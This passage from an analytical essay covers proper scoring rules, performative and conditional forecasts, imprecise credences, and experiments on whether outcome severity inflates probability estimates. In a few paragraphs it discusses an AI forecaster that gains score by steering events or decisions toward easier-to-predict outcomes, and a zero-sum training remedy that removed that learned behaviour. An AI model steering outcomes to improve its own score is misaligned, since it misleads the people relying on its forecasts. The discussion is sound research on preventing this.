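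The institute could restore honesty in this example by paying the analyst 0.88 whenever an incident occurs. An analyst who has reported 6% would then be indifferent to whether an incident occurs, and the best report would be 6%. Such a payment made no difference in the original proof because the report could not affect the event. However, the institute has to know the right forecast already to choose the right payment.

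For the Brier score generally, the best report (if it is not 0% or 100%) differs from the resulting probability by

r − f(r) = −f′(r)(1 − 2r)/2

where f′(r) is the rate at which the probability changes with the report. The gap disappears if the forecast has no effect or the report is 50%. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) proves a similar result for every strictly proper score in its model, in which honesty can be optimal only at 50%.

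Some forecasts bring about what they predict. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI system that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, while its readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run after a forecast of r is

f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9)

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. The expected Brier penalty is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, which means that accuracy gives the system no reason to prefer the forecast that would probably save the bank. The best report of all is 100%. It produces a run with probability 94.6% and has an expected penalty of only 0.054.

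Oesterheld and colleagues show that for any strictly proper score, there are situations with exactly one self-consistent forecast in which another report scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best report is almost never self-consistent unless it lies at an extreme. In their simulations with a quadratic score, errors of more than five to ten percentage points were common. For binary events, they found that if the forecast's influence is limited, a specially designed score can bring the best report arbitrarily close to a self-consistent one. They also proved that this is impossible for forecasts with more than two outcomes.

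A forecaster's record is also hard to judge when the forecasts can influence events. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) considers a prediction market that gives one side an 85% chance of winning, and then the other side wins. The market may have been wrong, or its forecast may have made the favored side complacent and motivated the other. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing what would have happened without the forecast. The same problem arises when a quiet year follows a warning, since both the forecaster's admirers and critics can cite the year as evidence for their view.

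### Forecasts conditional on the response

Sometimes no self-consistent forecast exists. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Authorities impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. Any forecast is then certain to be wrong, whether or not it is above 50%.

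The solution is to forecast the outbreak separately for each response. A forecast that the outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it is correct whatever the authorities do. Climate scientists similarly project temperatures under different levels of pollution. Such forecasts are reliable only if they affect the event solely through the responses they name. If a frightening forecast also led people to stay at home voluntarily, the forecaster would have to include that response too.

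Conditional forecasts also serve decision makers better. Sarma and colleagues argue that officials have made little use of forecasts partly because they cannot tell from a 20% chance of an event whether a particular policy would change that chance. Suppose an analyst forecasts an 8% chance of an incident without a new safeguard and a 2% chance with it. If an incident would cost 100, the safeguard saves 6 on average and is worth buying at any price below that. An analyst who wants people to adopt the safeguard can make the case by reporting both probabilities honestly.

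Scoring these forecasts is harder because only the forecast for the chosen response can be tested. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Othman and Sandholm, one option has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%, and the decision maker picks whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster has an expected Brier penalty of 0.25. If the forecaster falsely gives the better option a 20% chance, the decision maker picks the worse one. Its outcome is easier to predict, so the expected penalty falls to about 0.19, and the false forecast is never scored.

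Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, show how to design scores for this situation. If the decision maker always takes the option that looks best, no score can be strictly proper for all the forecasts, though some scores are strictly proper for the forecast about the chosen option and give no reason to lie about the others. Strictly proper scores are possible if the decision maker chooses partly at random and gives every option some chance. One method is to divide the score by the probability with which the chosen option was selected. For a safeguard against disasters, this might mean omitting the safeguard on a random 1% of occasions and multiplying the score by 100 on those occasions. Few people would accept the added danger to get better forecasts.

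Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores fail in general when forecasts influence the response, and they offer two solutions. The decision maker can give the forecaster a share in the result of the decision, plus a proper score small enough that the forecaster never gains by steering the decision towards a worse option. Alternatively, the evaluator can estimate how unpredictable the event was under the chosen response and subtract that part of the penalty, so that the forecaster gains nothing by steering towards a response that makes the event easier to predict. The estimate needs at least two comparable cases for each response that occurs, which an evaluator can collect for traffic jams but can hardly collect for catastrophes.

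Another solution is to make forecasters compete. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes asking two or more forecasters and making their rewards zero-sum, so that one gains only what the others lose. Unlike a prize for first place, each reward can be proportional to the difference in scores. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the decision towards an easier question, because the question becomes easier for the rivals too. The paper proves that forecasters in such a contest have no incentive to influence the choice of action, and that only zero-sum competition achieves this. In experiments in a simple artificial environment, models trained this way did not learn to steer outcomes even when the environment encouraged it. In models that had already learned to do so, zero-sum training removed the behaviour faster and more completely than taking away the reward for it.

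## Forecasters who are unsure of their own probability

An analyst who is scored with a proper rule, has no stake in an incident and has no influence over how people respond may still not know which probability to report. One line of evidence suggests a 0.1% chance of an incident this year, another suggests 10%, and the analyst cannot tell which is right. Narayanan and Kapoor think everyone who forecasts an AI catastrophe is in this position because the subject is too uncertain for a precise estimate. They recommend reporting the higher end of the range because the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates so heavily.

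This argument for rounding up is better than most because it doesn't depend on a private motive or concern for victims. But they concede in a footnote that a proper score rewards reporting the mean, which weakens the argument considerably. They add that the median might be closer to what people intuitively mean by a true belief. They are right about the incentive, and the mean is below the top of the range unless the forecaster is sure that the top is correct.

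### Why the best report is the mean

Write S₁(r) for the penalty after a report of r if the event happens, and S₀(r) for the penalty if it does not. If the right probability is θ, the expected penalty is

θ S₁(r) + (1 − θ) S₀(r)

For a fixed report, this is linear in θ. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, prove the same for any action whose loss depends on an uncertain outcome. Now average over the values of θ that the forecaster considers possible, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. Because the expression is linear, the average depends only on the mean of θ, written m:

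m S₁(r) + (1 − m) S₀(r)

Suppose a forecaster is unsure of their own probability, and the values they consider possible have a weighted average of m. For any given report, their expected penalty is the same as that of a forecaster with a credence of m and no doubts. Under a strictly proper score, the best report is therefore m, however the doubt is spread around it.

If 0.1% and 10% seem equally likely to be right, m is 5.05%. In 2,000 questions like this, 1,000 of each kind, the analyst should expect one event from the first thousand and 100 from the second. That makes 101 events in 2,000 questions, or 5.05%. Other reports add the following to the expected penalty:

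| Report | Added penalty, Brier | Added penalty, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0025 | 0.150 |
| 1% | 0.0016 | 0.042 |
| 5.05% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.0025 | 0.016 |

The argument for rounding up is partly right. If the analyst had to choose between the two ends of the range, the logarithmic score would strongly favour 10%, as the last column shows. But the analyst can report any number, and the mean, 5.05%, does better than either end. This holds even if the lower estimate is exactly zero. Reporting zero would then risk an infinite penalty, but the mean would be 5%, which avoids it.

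A forecast that has not been adjusted for the stakes can still look cautious. Suppose a forecaster thinks 0.1% and 10% are equally likely to be the right probability. People who think about rare events in orders of magnitude may find 1% the natural compromise, since it is ten times the lower figure and a tenth of the higher one, and may suspect anyone who reports 5.05% of padding the forecast. But 5.05% is the mean of the two estimates, and the mean is the best report under either score, so 1% is too low. The higher estimate can dominate the mean even when it is probably wrong. If 10% has only a one-in-ten chance of being right and 0.1% is right otherwise, the mean is 1.09%, and the higher estimate contributes 1 percentage point of that.

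The median has the same weakness as the ratio midpoint, because it can differ from the probability of the event. Suppose that 0.1%, 1% and 10% are equally likely to be right. The median is 1%, but the probability is the average, so the event will happen after about 3.7% of such forecasts. A hospital group with an action threshold of 2% should therefore take the precaution, even though the median is below the threshold.

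Doubt about θ does affect the analyst's later forecasts. Suppose the analyst believes that the chance of an incident is the same every year and is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. The chance of ten years without an incident is 99% if the lower figure is right and 35% if the higher one is, so after ten such years the analyst's forecast for the next year should fall from 5.05% to about 2.7%. An analyst who had been certain that the annual chance was 5.05% would have no reason to change the forecast.

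### How long an inflated forecast stays hidden

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster who exaggerates small risks cannot be identified from a record of scores. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. In both sets, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, but never reports less than 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor find that each must answer about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, before F has a 95% chance of the better score. They call the exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable".

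The two forecasters' methods differ only when the true probability is below G's floor, ε = 1%, which is true of a fraction ε of the questions. Averaged over all questions, F's advantage is of order ε² under the logarithmic score and ε³ under the Brier score. The scores vary much more, with an estimated variance of about 0.1. The number of questions needed to detect this advantage grows with the variance divided by the square of the advantage, so it is of order 1/ε⁴ = 10⁸ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ = 10¹² for the Brier score.

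These are orders of magnitude, and keeping the constants makes the task look harder still. F's average advantage is close to ε²/4 under the logarithmic score and ε³/3 under the Brier score. To be 95% sure of being ahead, F needs a total advantage of about 1.645 standard deviations, so the number of questions is roughly

N = 2.7 × variance / (average advantage)²

When the forecasters answer different questions, the difference between their logarithmic scores has a variance of 0.5, which makes N about 2 billion. The difference between their Brier scores has a variance of 0.078, which makes N about 2 trillion.

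The result depends heavily on giving F and G different questions, though. When F happens to draw a set of harder questions, the luck of the draw swamps the tiny difference in skill. If they answer the same questions, their scores are identical on the 99% of questions where the true probability is above 1%, and that noise disappears. All the remaining variance comes from the questions on which they disagree. It is about ε²/4 for the logarithmic score and ε⁴/3 for the Brier score:

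| | Logarithmic | Brier |
|---|---|---|
| F's average advantage | ε²/4 | ε³/3 |
| Variance, different questions | 0.5 | 0.078 |
| Questions needed | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Variance, same questions | ε²/4 | ε⁴/3 |
| Questions needed | 10.8/ε² = 108,000 | 8.1/ε² = 81,000 |

The lower figures are slight underestimates, because the comparison depends on only four or five events on the disputed questions, too few for the usual bell-curve approximation to be accurate. Correcting for this raises them to about 135,000 and 100,000. Either way, roughly a hundred thousand shared questions are enough under both scores. If the questions were not shared, F would need more than ten thousand times as many under the logarithmic score and about 20 million times as many under the Brier score.

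Even this number is high, mainly because 99% of the questions are irrelevant. An evaluator who suspects that G exaggerates small risks can ask only about events that F gives a probability below 1%, and will then need little more than a thousand questions.

A crude exaggeration shows up sooner. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens. If the forecaster's probabilities were right, the chance of such a run would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A rival who gave each event one chance in a million would have considered the run almost certain. The record therefore favours the rival by about 20 to 1, and under the logarithmic score the forecaster's total penalty is larger than the rival's by 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20.

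The same 300 questions would also reveal the opposite mistake, an underestimate. If each event had a 1% chance, the chance that at least one happened would be 95%, and the rival would receive a penalty of 13.8 for it. So Narayanan and Kapoor are right that underestimates bring more dramatic penalties, but an exaggeration of this size also brings a penalty.

The events have to be independent. If a single hidden cause would produce all 300 or none, a run without events has a 99% chance and provides almost no evidence. The scoring rules also penalize small exaggerations very little. On the questions where G's reports are too high, the exaggeration adds an average of only 0.0025 to the expected logarithmic penalty and 0.00003 to the expected Brier penalty. The rules still give no reason to exaggerate, but a forecaster with even a mild private reason to do so would accept penalties that small.

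### Hedging when the world may have changed

In *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) give a more careful argument for departing from an honest forecast. They point out that a proper score guarantees honesty only if the forecaster reports a considered belief about what will happen, and that in practice many forecasts come from a statistical model that might be wrong. A forecaster who knows this may ask in which direction it is better to err.

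They study forecasts of quantities, such as a waiting time or a number of deaths. Their forecaster knows the distribution that produced the past data but suspects that its scale has since changed. The forecaster thinks the scale is as likely to have grown by any given factor as to have shrunk by it, and must report a distribution from the original family. Such a forecaster can often expect a better score by reporting a different scale from the one in the data.

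Suppose the time until the next AI incident has an exponential distribution, meaning that the risk is constant over time, and past data imply an average wait of 10 years. The true average may since have halved to 5 years or doubled to 20, with equal probability. If the analyst has to report an exponential distribution, reporting an average wait of 12.5 years gives the best expected logarithmic score. The best report is about 11.4 years under a score that adds up Brier scores across all possible waiting times, and about 8.8 years under the quadratic score for continuous quantities.

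The direction of the hedge depends on which of the three scores is used, so it can hardly be a general rule of caution. Under the logarithmic score, the hedge lengthens the forecast wait and so lowers the forecast risk in the near future, which is the wrong direction for a safety-minded analyst. The chance of an incident within a year is 9.5% if the average wait is 10 years and 7.7% if it is 12.5 years.

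The analyst would do better to report an equal mixture of the distribution with an average of 5 years and the one with an average of 20. Buchweitz and colleagues acknowledge that this mixture has the lowest expected penalty. Their forecaster cannot use it because it lies outside the exponential family and the forecaster does not know how likely each change of scale is.

The first of these difficulties does not arise when forecasting a yes-or-no event, because a mixture of two probabilities is itself a probability, whereas a mixture of two exponential distributions is not exponential. The one-year chance of an incident is 18.1% if the average wait is 5 years and 4.9% if it is 20 years, so the analyst should report their average, 11.5%. This is higher than the original model's 9.5%, but it isn't shading, because 11.5% is what the analyst believes after allowing for the possible change.

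The same reasoning applies to a model that gives a probability directly. Suppose a model gives a 5% chance of an incident, and the analyst thinks the true odds are equally likely to be three times as high or one-third as high. The two possible probabilities are 13.6% and 1.7%, so the analyst reports their mean, 7.7%. The same doubt would lower a forecast of 95% to 92.3% and leave a forecast of 50% unchanged, whereas a safety margin would raise all three.

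The second difficulty remains even for binary events. A forecaster who cannot say how likely the world is to have changed, or by how much, cannot calculate an average to report.

The asymmetries that Buchweitz and colleagues describe also affect how evaluators rank forecasters. Among ten leading forecasters of COVID-19 deaths in the United States, the four with the widest forecasts ranked an average of two places higher under the logarithmic score than under the one that adds up Brier scores, while the four with the narrowest ranked an average of 1.75 places lower. Forecasters who want to win a ranking may notice this, but they cannot widen a forecast of a binary event without changing the probability.

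### Precautionary estimates of failure rates

Engineers sometimes raise an estimate on purpose, with a formula to justify it. Norstrøm (1996), in *The Use of Precautionary Loss Functions in Risk Analysis*, was concerned that an estimate that is too low can lead a company to skip a safety measure it needs. The usual squared error also permits an estimate of zero, which amounts to declaring that there is no risk. Norstrøm therefore proposed losses that grow without limit as the estimate approaches zero. The simplest, for an estimate a of an unknown failure rate θ, is

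(a − θ)²/a

Under this formula, an estimate of half the true rate is exactly as bad as an estimate of twice the true rate. Averaging over the engineer's uncertainty about θ and minimizing gives

a = √(mean² + variance)

which is above the mean whenever there is any uncertainty. In Norstrøm's example, data on an offshore pump imply a mean failure rate of 51.7 per million hours, with a variance almost as large as the square of the mean. The precautionary estimate is 68.7, an increase of 33%. With more data the variance would shrink, and so would the margin.

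This mathematics is correct, and it does raise the estimate. Unlike a scoring rule, though, the loss compares the estimate with the true failure rate, which nobody observes, instead of with whether the pump fails. The loss contains θ², so it isn't linear in θ, and the estimate depends on the spread of the engineer's beliefs as well as their mean. For the analyst who thinks 0.1% and 10% equally likely to be right, the precautionary estimate would be 7.1%, compared with a mean of 5.05%.

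It would be a mistake to grade forecasts of actual events with the same formula. Put the outcome in place of θ, counted as 1 or 0, and the expected loss for a forecaster with credence p is

p(1 − a)²/a + (1 − p)a = p/a − 2p + a

This is lowest at a = √p. An analyst who believes the probability is 5% would do best to report 22%, and one who believes it is one in a million would do best to report 0.1%. The precautionary formula is therefore an improper scoring rule, and it rewards analysts for greatly overstating the probability of rare disasters.

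The pump estimate of 68.7 failures per million hours is better understood as a planning figure, like the hospital manager's 190 beds. At that rate, a pump running all year would fail 0.60 times on average, compared with 0.45 times at a rate of 51.7. A company that runs 100 such pumps and replaces each one when it fails should expect about 45 failures in a year, though it may have good reason to stock 60 replacements. If an engineer reports 60 as the expected number and a manager then adds a margin, the company will pay for two margins against the same risk.

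### When the argument itself may be wrong

For extremely small probabilities, doubt about the reasoning can matter more than anything in the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a scientific report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure, they point out, is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument,

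P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If the argument is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds one in a million to the total. A reader of the report should put the chance of catastrophe at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure.

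One in a thousand is, if anything, too low an estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite studies of hospitals, where staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time despite having strong reasons to be careful.

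Their main case is the safety of particle colliders. A study for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter at less than 2 in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one, which is far higher than the estimated risk. Five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it had seemed that high-energy collisions are safe. Their corrected argument put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the collider had not been dangerous after all, but nobody could have known that before the gap was fixed.

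Like a safety margin, this correction raises the probability, but it is made because the argument may be wrong, and its size depends on how reliable the argument is, not on how bad the catastrophe would be. It lowers probabilities near 100%, so an argument that disaster is 99.9999% certain should leave a reader less sure than that. It makes little difference to less extreme probabilities. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the analyst's 5% rests on a mistake, and the chance of an incident would then be 20%, the credence should be 6.5%. If the chance would then be 1%, the credence should be 4.6%.

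An ordinary safety margin is a poor way to account for possible errors in a forecast. Ord and colleagues warn that choosing the most pessimistic values compatible with the data is not enough, because the model that uses them may be wrong. Multiplying every estimate by ten would raise one in a billion to one in a hundred million, which is still a hundred times too low in their example, and would raise 5% to 50%.

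Better evidence can lower the estimate again. Suppose two independent arguments both imply a risk of one in a billion, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. The chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when both are flawed is still one in a thousand, the total risk falls to about two in a billion. A later study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments in sequence, so that if one failed, the next would still give reason to think the collider was safe.

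High stakes affect how much of this checking is worth doing. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths adds 1,000 expected deaths, which would justify a lot of work, while the same extra chance of a house fire would not. The checking may raise or lower the credence.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters must allow for errors in their models. They argue, however, that no model can be used to estimate the chance that it is itself wrong, so a forecast that allows for this must be a guess. Ord and colleagues agree that accurate values for the extra terms usually can't be found, but they think even a crude guess is better than taking one in a billion at face value. They say that even if there were a 90% chance that their own method was mistaken and the report's figure should stand, a reader should still put the probability at about one in ten million. This is persuasive for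 estimates that small. For an estimate of 5%, where the correction could go either way, a guess about model error may add very little.

### Credences that are ranges

All these calculations require weights, which some forecasters do not have. An analyst may think the chance of an incident is between 2% and 10% but have no view on whether some values in that range are more likely than others or all are equally likely. Philosophers call this an imprecise credence and represent it by a set of probabilities. Such models have a long history, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*.

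A proper score gives this analyst only partial guidance. Reporting 2% is better than reporting 10% if the right probability is 2%, but worse if it is 10%. The analyst cannot rank two reports unless one does at least as well as the other for every probability in the range. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, trace the difficulty of scoring imprecise forecasts to this kind of indecision. But reporting 20% has a higher expected penalty than reporting 10% for every probability between 2% and 10%, so the analyst still has no reason to go above the top of the range, however severe the incident would be.

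An analyst could settle on one number by preparing for the worst case. If the analyst reports r and the probability is p, the expected Brier penalty is r² + p(1 − 2r), which rises with p for any report below 50%. The worst case is therefore the top of the analyst's range, p = 10%, and reporting 10% minimizes the expected penalty there. Grünwald and Dawid prove more generally that, under suitable conditions, minimizing the worst expected loss means acting on the most uncertain distribution in the set. For a binary event, that is the probability closest to 50%.

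This is probably the best defence of reporting the higher end of a range, and it works for both the Brier score and the logarithmic score. But the rule guards against a bad score and ignores how harmful the event would be. If the range were 90% to 98%, it would pick 90%, the lowest probability in the range. If the range were 2% to 10%, it would pick 10% for a shower of rain as well as for a disaster. Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether people should use the rule.

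A cautious analyst might instead prefer to minimize the largest avoidable penalty across the range. The avoidable penalty is the part of the expected penalty that a forecaster who knew the right probability would not receive. This approach means reporting 6%, the middle of the range, under the Brier score and about 5.5% under the logarithmic score, even though the logarithmic score is the one that supposedly calls for rounding up.

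The analyst could instead report the range itself, as a lower and an upper probability. *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011) shows that no continuous score that gives a single number can be strictly proper for such forecasts, so a dishonest range can sometimes be expected to score at least as well as the honest one.

Scoring a full description of the analyst's doubt, with a weight on each possible probability, is no easier. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) considers machine-learning systems that predict a distribution over possible probabilities. Engineers had proposed many training penalties for such systems, but the paper proves that no penalty meeting certain reasonable conditions gives a system the incentive to state its uncertainty faithfully. Some penalties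 favour distributions that are too narrow, and others favour distributions that are too wide.

Strict propriety is impossible because the expected penalty is linear in the probability. Suppose one analyst is certain that the probability of an incident is 5.05%, while another thinks 0.1% and 10% are equally likely to be right. Both give the incident a 5.05% chance, so they expect the same penalty for any report, however detailed. A score based on that one outcome therefore cannot make a different report uniquely best for each analyst. Bengs and colleagues say in their discussion that a suitable test would need observations of the probabilities themselves, and such data cannot exist.

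An institute can detect some of this doubt by asking about pairs of events. Suppose two companies have the same unknown chance of an incident, and the incidents are otherwise independent. The analyst who is certain of 5.05% gives a 0.26% chance that both happen. The analyst who gives equal weight to 0.1% and 10% puts it at 0.50%, because if one incident happens, the higher figure is probably right. The institute can ask for the probability of one incident and the probability of both, and grade each with an ordinary Brier score. Comparing the two answers shows how widely the analyst's estimates are spread, but only if the analyst can assign weights to them.

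Singh and colleagues score ranges by involving the person who will use the forecast. A decision maker who receives a range needs a method for turning it into a decision, such as averaging or assuming the worst. If the decision maker announces the method beforehand, the forecaster can use it to compare possible reports, but may then have no reason to report the rest of the range correctly. Singh and colleagues therefore have the decision maker announce only the probability of using each method, and they prove that a score randomized in this way can be strictly proper for ranges.

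Suppose a coin toss decides whether the institute will score the bottom of the analyst's range or the top, and the analyst agrees to judge each score by the corresponding end of their own range. The analyst then does best to report the honest ends of the range, 2% and 10%. This result depends heavily on the agreement, because an analyst who does not accept the decision maker's way of settling the doubt is as undecided as before.

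Some philosophers doubt that a rational person should have a range of probabilities at all. *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (Schoenfield 2017) argues that, given some plausible assumptions about how to measure accuracy, people who think the aim of belief is accuracy must deny that evidence can require an imprecise credence. Even the weaker claim that imprecise credences are permissible causes problems for them. If this is right, the analyst who wavers between 2% and 10% should settle on a single credence, and the proof then applies again. Someone who values ranges for other reasons, such as their honesty about thin evidence, need not accept this argument.

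The analyst can publish the range and leave the choice to the people who have to act. A hospital group with an action threshold of 1% should take the precaution, because every probability in the range is above 1%. A group with a threshold of 15%, which is above the whole range, should not. A group with a threshold of 5% cannot decide from the forecast alone, and may reasonably choose to be careful because its patients have a lot to lose. If the analyst had published only the 10%, that group would have taken the precaution without learning that the evidence did not settle the question.

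## Whether stakes change beliefs, and whether they should

The proof that a proper score rewards honesty starts from whatever credence the analyst holds, even if the severity of an incident has already inflated it. Psychologists have tested whether severity raises people's estimates, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether it may legitimately do so.

### Severity in experiments

The "slight chance" result that Weber explained by unequal consequences of error comes from her 1990 work with Denis Hilton. Most of their participants gave the phrase a higher probability for gastric disturbances than for skin cancer, because stomach trouble is more common. The effect of severity appeared only when Weber and Hilton allowed for how common people thought each condition was.

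Most of the research has trouble separating the effect of severity from the effect of rarity. Severe events are usually rarer than mild ones, and people tend to overestimate small probabilities whatever the event. Radiographers, for example, have overestimated the chance that a lesion is a malignant tumour, but they may have done so because the condition is rare rather than because it is serious. A good experiment on severity therefore has to hold the true probability fixed.

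Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, showed people a probability as a grid of 2,236 coloured dots, which stood for the trees in an orchard. Participants estimated the chance that a farmer's young daughter, picking an apple at random, would take one from a tree of the colour that marked bad apples. The bad apples were fatally poisonous in one version of the story and only sour in the other. The grids had too many dots to count, and both groups saw the same ones, so any difference between their estimates had to come from the story.

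People who read about poison gave higher estimates. Harris (2009), in the thesis *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability*, describes the five experiments in the article and two that the article left out, both about a falling bomb:

| Experiment | Participants analysed | Comparison | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | 73 | Poisonous or sour apples | 9% |
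| Orchard, repeated | 100 | Poisonous or sour apples | 4% |
| Orchard, new colours and proportions | 227 | Poisonous or sour apples | 2% |
| Falling bomb | 61 | City or empty fields | 0.1% |
| Falling bomb, with a grid | 110 | City or empty fields | 0.4% |
| Orchard, always poisonous | 192 | Farmer can or cannot act | 3% |
| Pilot training | 205 | Town or wasteland | 2% |

The last column shows how much of the variation in participants' average estimates the comparison explains. The reported statistics imply that poison raised the average estimate by about five percentage points in the first experiment and about three in each of the next two. These effects are smaller than the error people made when the apples were merely sour. On the grid where fewer than 5% of the trees were bad, people who had read about sour apples estimated 13% on average, which is more than eight points too high.

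In the bomb experiments, severity made no detectable difference to people's probability estimates. The scenario was that a plane was running out of fuel, the pilot had to drop the bomb, and nobody could control where it landed. Harris attributed the result to this lack of control. An underestimate does more harm than an overestimate only if someone might act on the number, so when nobody can change the outcome, there is no reason to bias the estimate up or down.

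The remaining two experiments tested this idea. In one, the apples were always poisonous. Some participants read that the farmer had run out of ways to keep his daughter out of the orchard, while others read that he wanted an estimate to help him decide whether to put up an electric fence. The second group's estimates were about three points higher. This counts against the simpler theory that fear inflates estimates, since fear should be at least as strong when nothing can be done.

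In the other, debris from training flights might fall on a town or on wasteland. People gave higher estimates for the more severe outcome when the air force was still choosing a site, but not when it had no alternative. The direct test of whether control changed the effect of severity was not statistically significant, so the evidence that control matters is weaker than the evidence that severity does.

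Control might also explain why Weber and Hilton's results varied with their materials. According to Harris, severity had a reliable effect only in four scenarios taken from an earlier study. The severe scenario among these concerned a flu shot with possible life-threatening side effects, which the patient could refuse. In the scenarios Weber and Hilton wrote themselves, a doctor at a check-up mentioned the chance of an ulcer or influenza, and the patient had nothing to decide.

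Adam Harris and Adam Corner studied verbal probabilities again in 2011. As Liefgreen and colleagues describe the result, people took "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" to mean a higher probability when a rise in sea level would make an island disappear than when high cliffs protected it. The rise was the same in both cases, so its rarity cannot explain the difference.

### Later tests

Later experiments found that severity affected estimates even when people had little or no control over the outcome. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, asked 389 people online to estimate the chance of at least two sixes in four throws of a die, and the chance that a container dropped from the air would land on a watercourse. People gave higher estimates if the sixes would lose someone $100, or if the container would poison a city, than if there would be little or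 no consequence. Severity explained about 2.5% of the variation in the estimates. Neither story mentioned a decision that the estimate could inform, although participants might have imagined turning down the bet.

The same researchers then used real money with 200 people on a London campus. A player would draw a counter four times from a bag of six, putting it back after each draw. One counter was red, and a player with £5 at stake would lose the money if it came up at least once. The average estimate of that chance was 45.7% with the money at stake and 37.2% without it. The true chance is 51.8%, so here the stakes made the average estimate more accurate.

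When they repeated the experiment with a clearer procedure and analysed 189 participants, severity had no overall effect. They could not explain why the results differed, but it may be chance, since a combined analysis found no significant difference between the two experiments.

Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, suggested another explanation besides control, that people mistake their agitation about an outcome for a sign that it is likely. If so, high stakes should raise estimates of good outcomes as well as bad ones. de Molière and Harris (2016), in *Conceptual and direct replications fail to support the stake-likelihood hypothesis*, could not reproduce Vosgerau's results, and their pooled analysis favoured no effect. Four experiments in Harris's thesis also found that the prospect of something very good did not raise estimates.

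Dread can apparently lead people to overlook a danger as well as to exaggerate it. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,714 participants, who were less likely to identify a visual pattern correctly when it could bring an electric shock or a loss of money. The effect was stronger when the patterns were more ambiguous.

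Results from professional forecasters are also mixed. In a pilot study of 150 participants, Liefgreen and colleagues found an effect of severity in the Philippines but not in Indonesia, the reverse of what their main study found. The link was more consistent when severity was measured by the forecasters' own ratings. In every country, those who rated an impact as more severe also tended to put it in a higher likelihood category.

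Severity probably raises estimates a little in tasks like the orchard one, though not in every task. None of these experiments shows anything close to a rise from 5% to 20%.

### Changed beliefs and changed reports

An estimate given to a researcher is a report, so a higher estimate need not mean a higher credence. Harris separates the process into gathering evidence, forming an internal estimate and reporting it. Everyone looked at the same grid, so the evidence is unlikely to explain the difference in estimates. Harris thinks severity changed the internal estimate. One reason for this view is that the participants who wrote in afterwards wanted to know only how accurate they had been.

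The thesis also cites an experiment by Bottom and Paese in which pairs of people bargained over a used truck. Each person guessed the most extreme price the other would accept, and the guesses leaned in the guesser's favour. The other person never saw the guess, so there was nothing to gain from misreporting it. Some participants still believed their guess after the other person revealed the real figure, and concluded that the other person was lying.

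This is suggestive, but guessing a price is a different task from the one in the fence experiment, where participants advised a father about his daughter's safety. Someone who privately thought the risk was 5% might tell him 8% to make sure he acted. Such exaggeration would explain the higher estimates in that experiment equally well.

None of the severity experiments by Harris and colleagues paid people by a proper score. Participants received a flat payment, course credit or nothing for their estimates, and the £5 in the bag experiment depended on the draw, not on how accurate the estimate was. People therefore had no financial reason to report their actual credences. A better test would pay small sums by a proper score and tell participants that nobody would act on their answers. If severity still raised the estimates, a change in belief would be the more likely explanation.

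The weather forecasters are a clearer case of severity changing the report. They read the likelihood as a number before choosing a category, so severity gave them no reason to think the impact more likely and changed only how they described the likelihood. This did not seem deliberate, because the strategy they said they would use had almost no correlation (0.03) with what they had done. When they later translated categories back into numbers, they gave higher numbers for severe impacts, which added to the first distortion.

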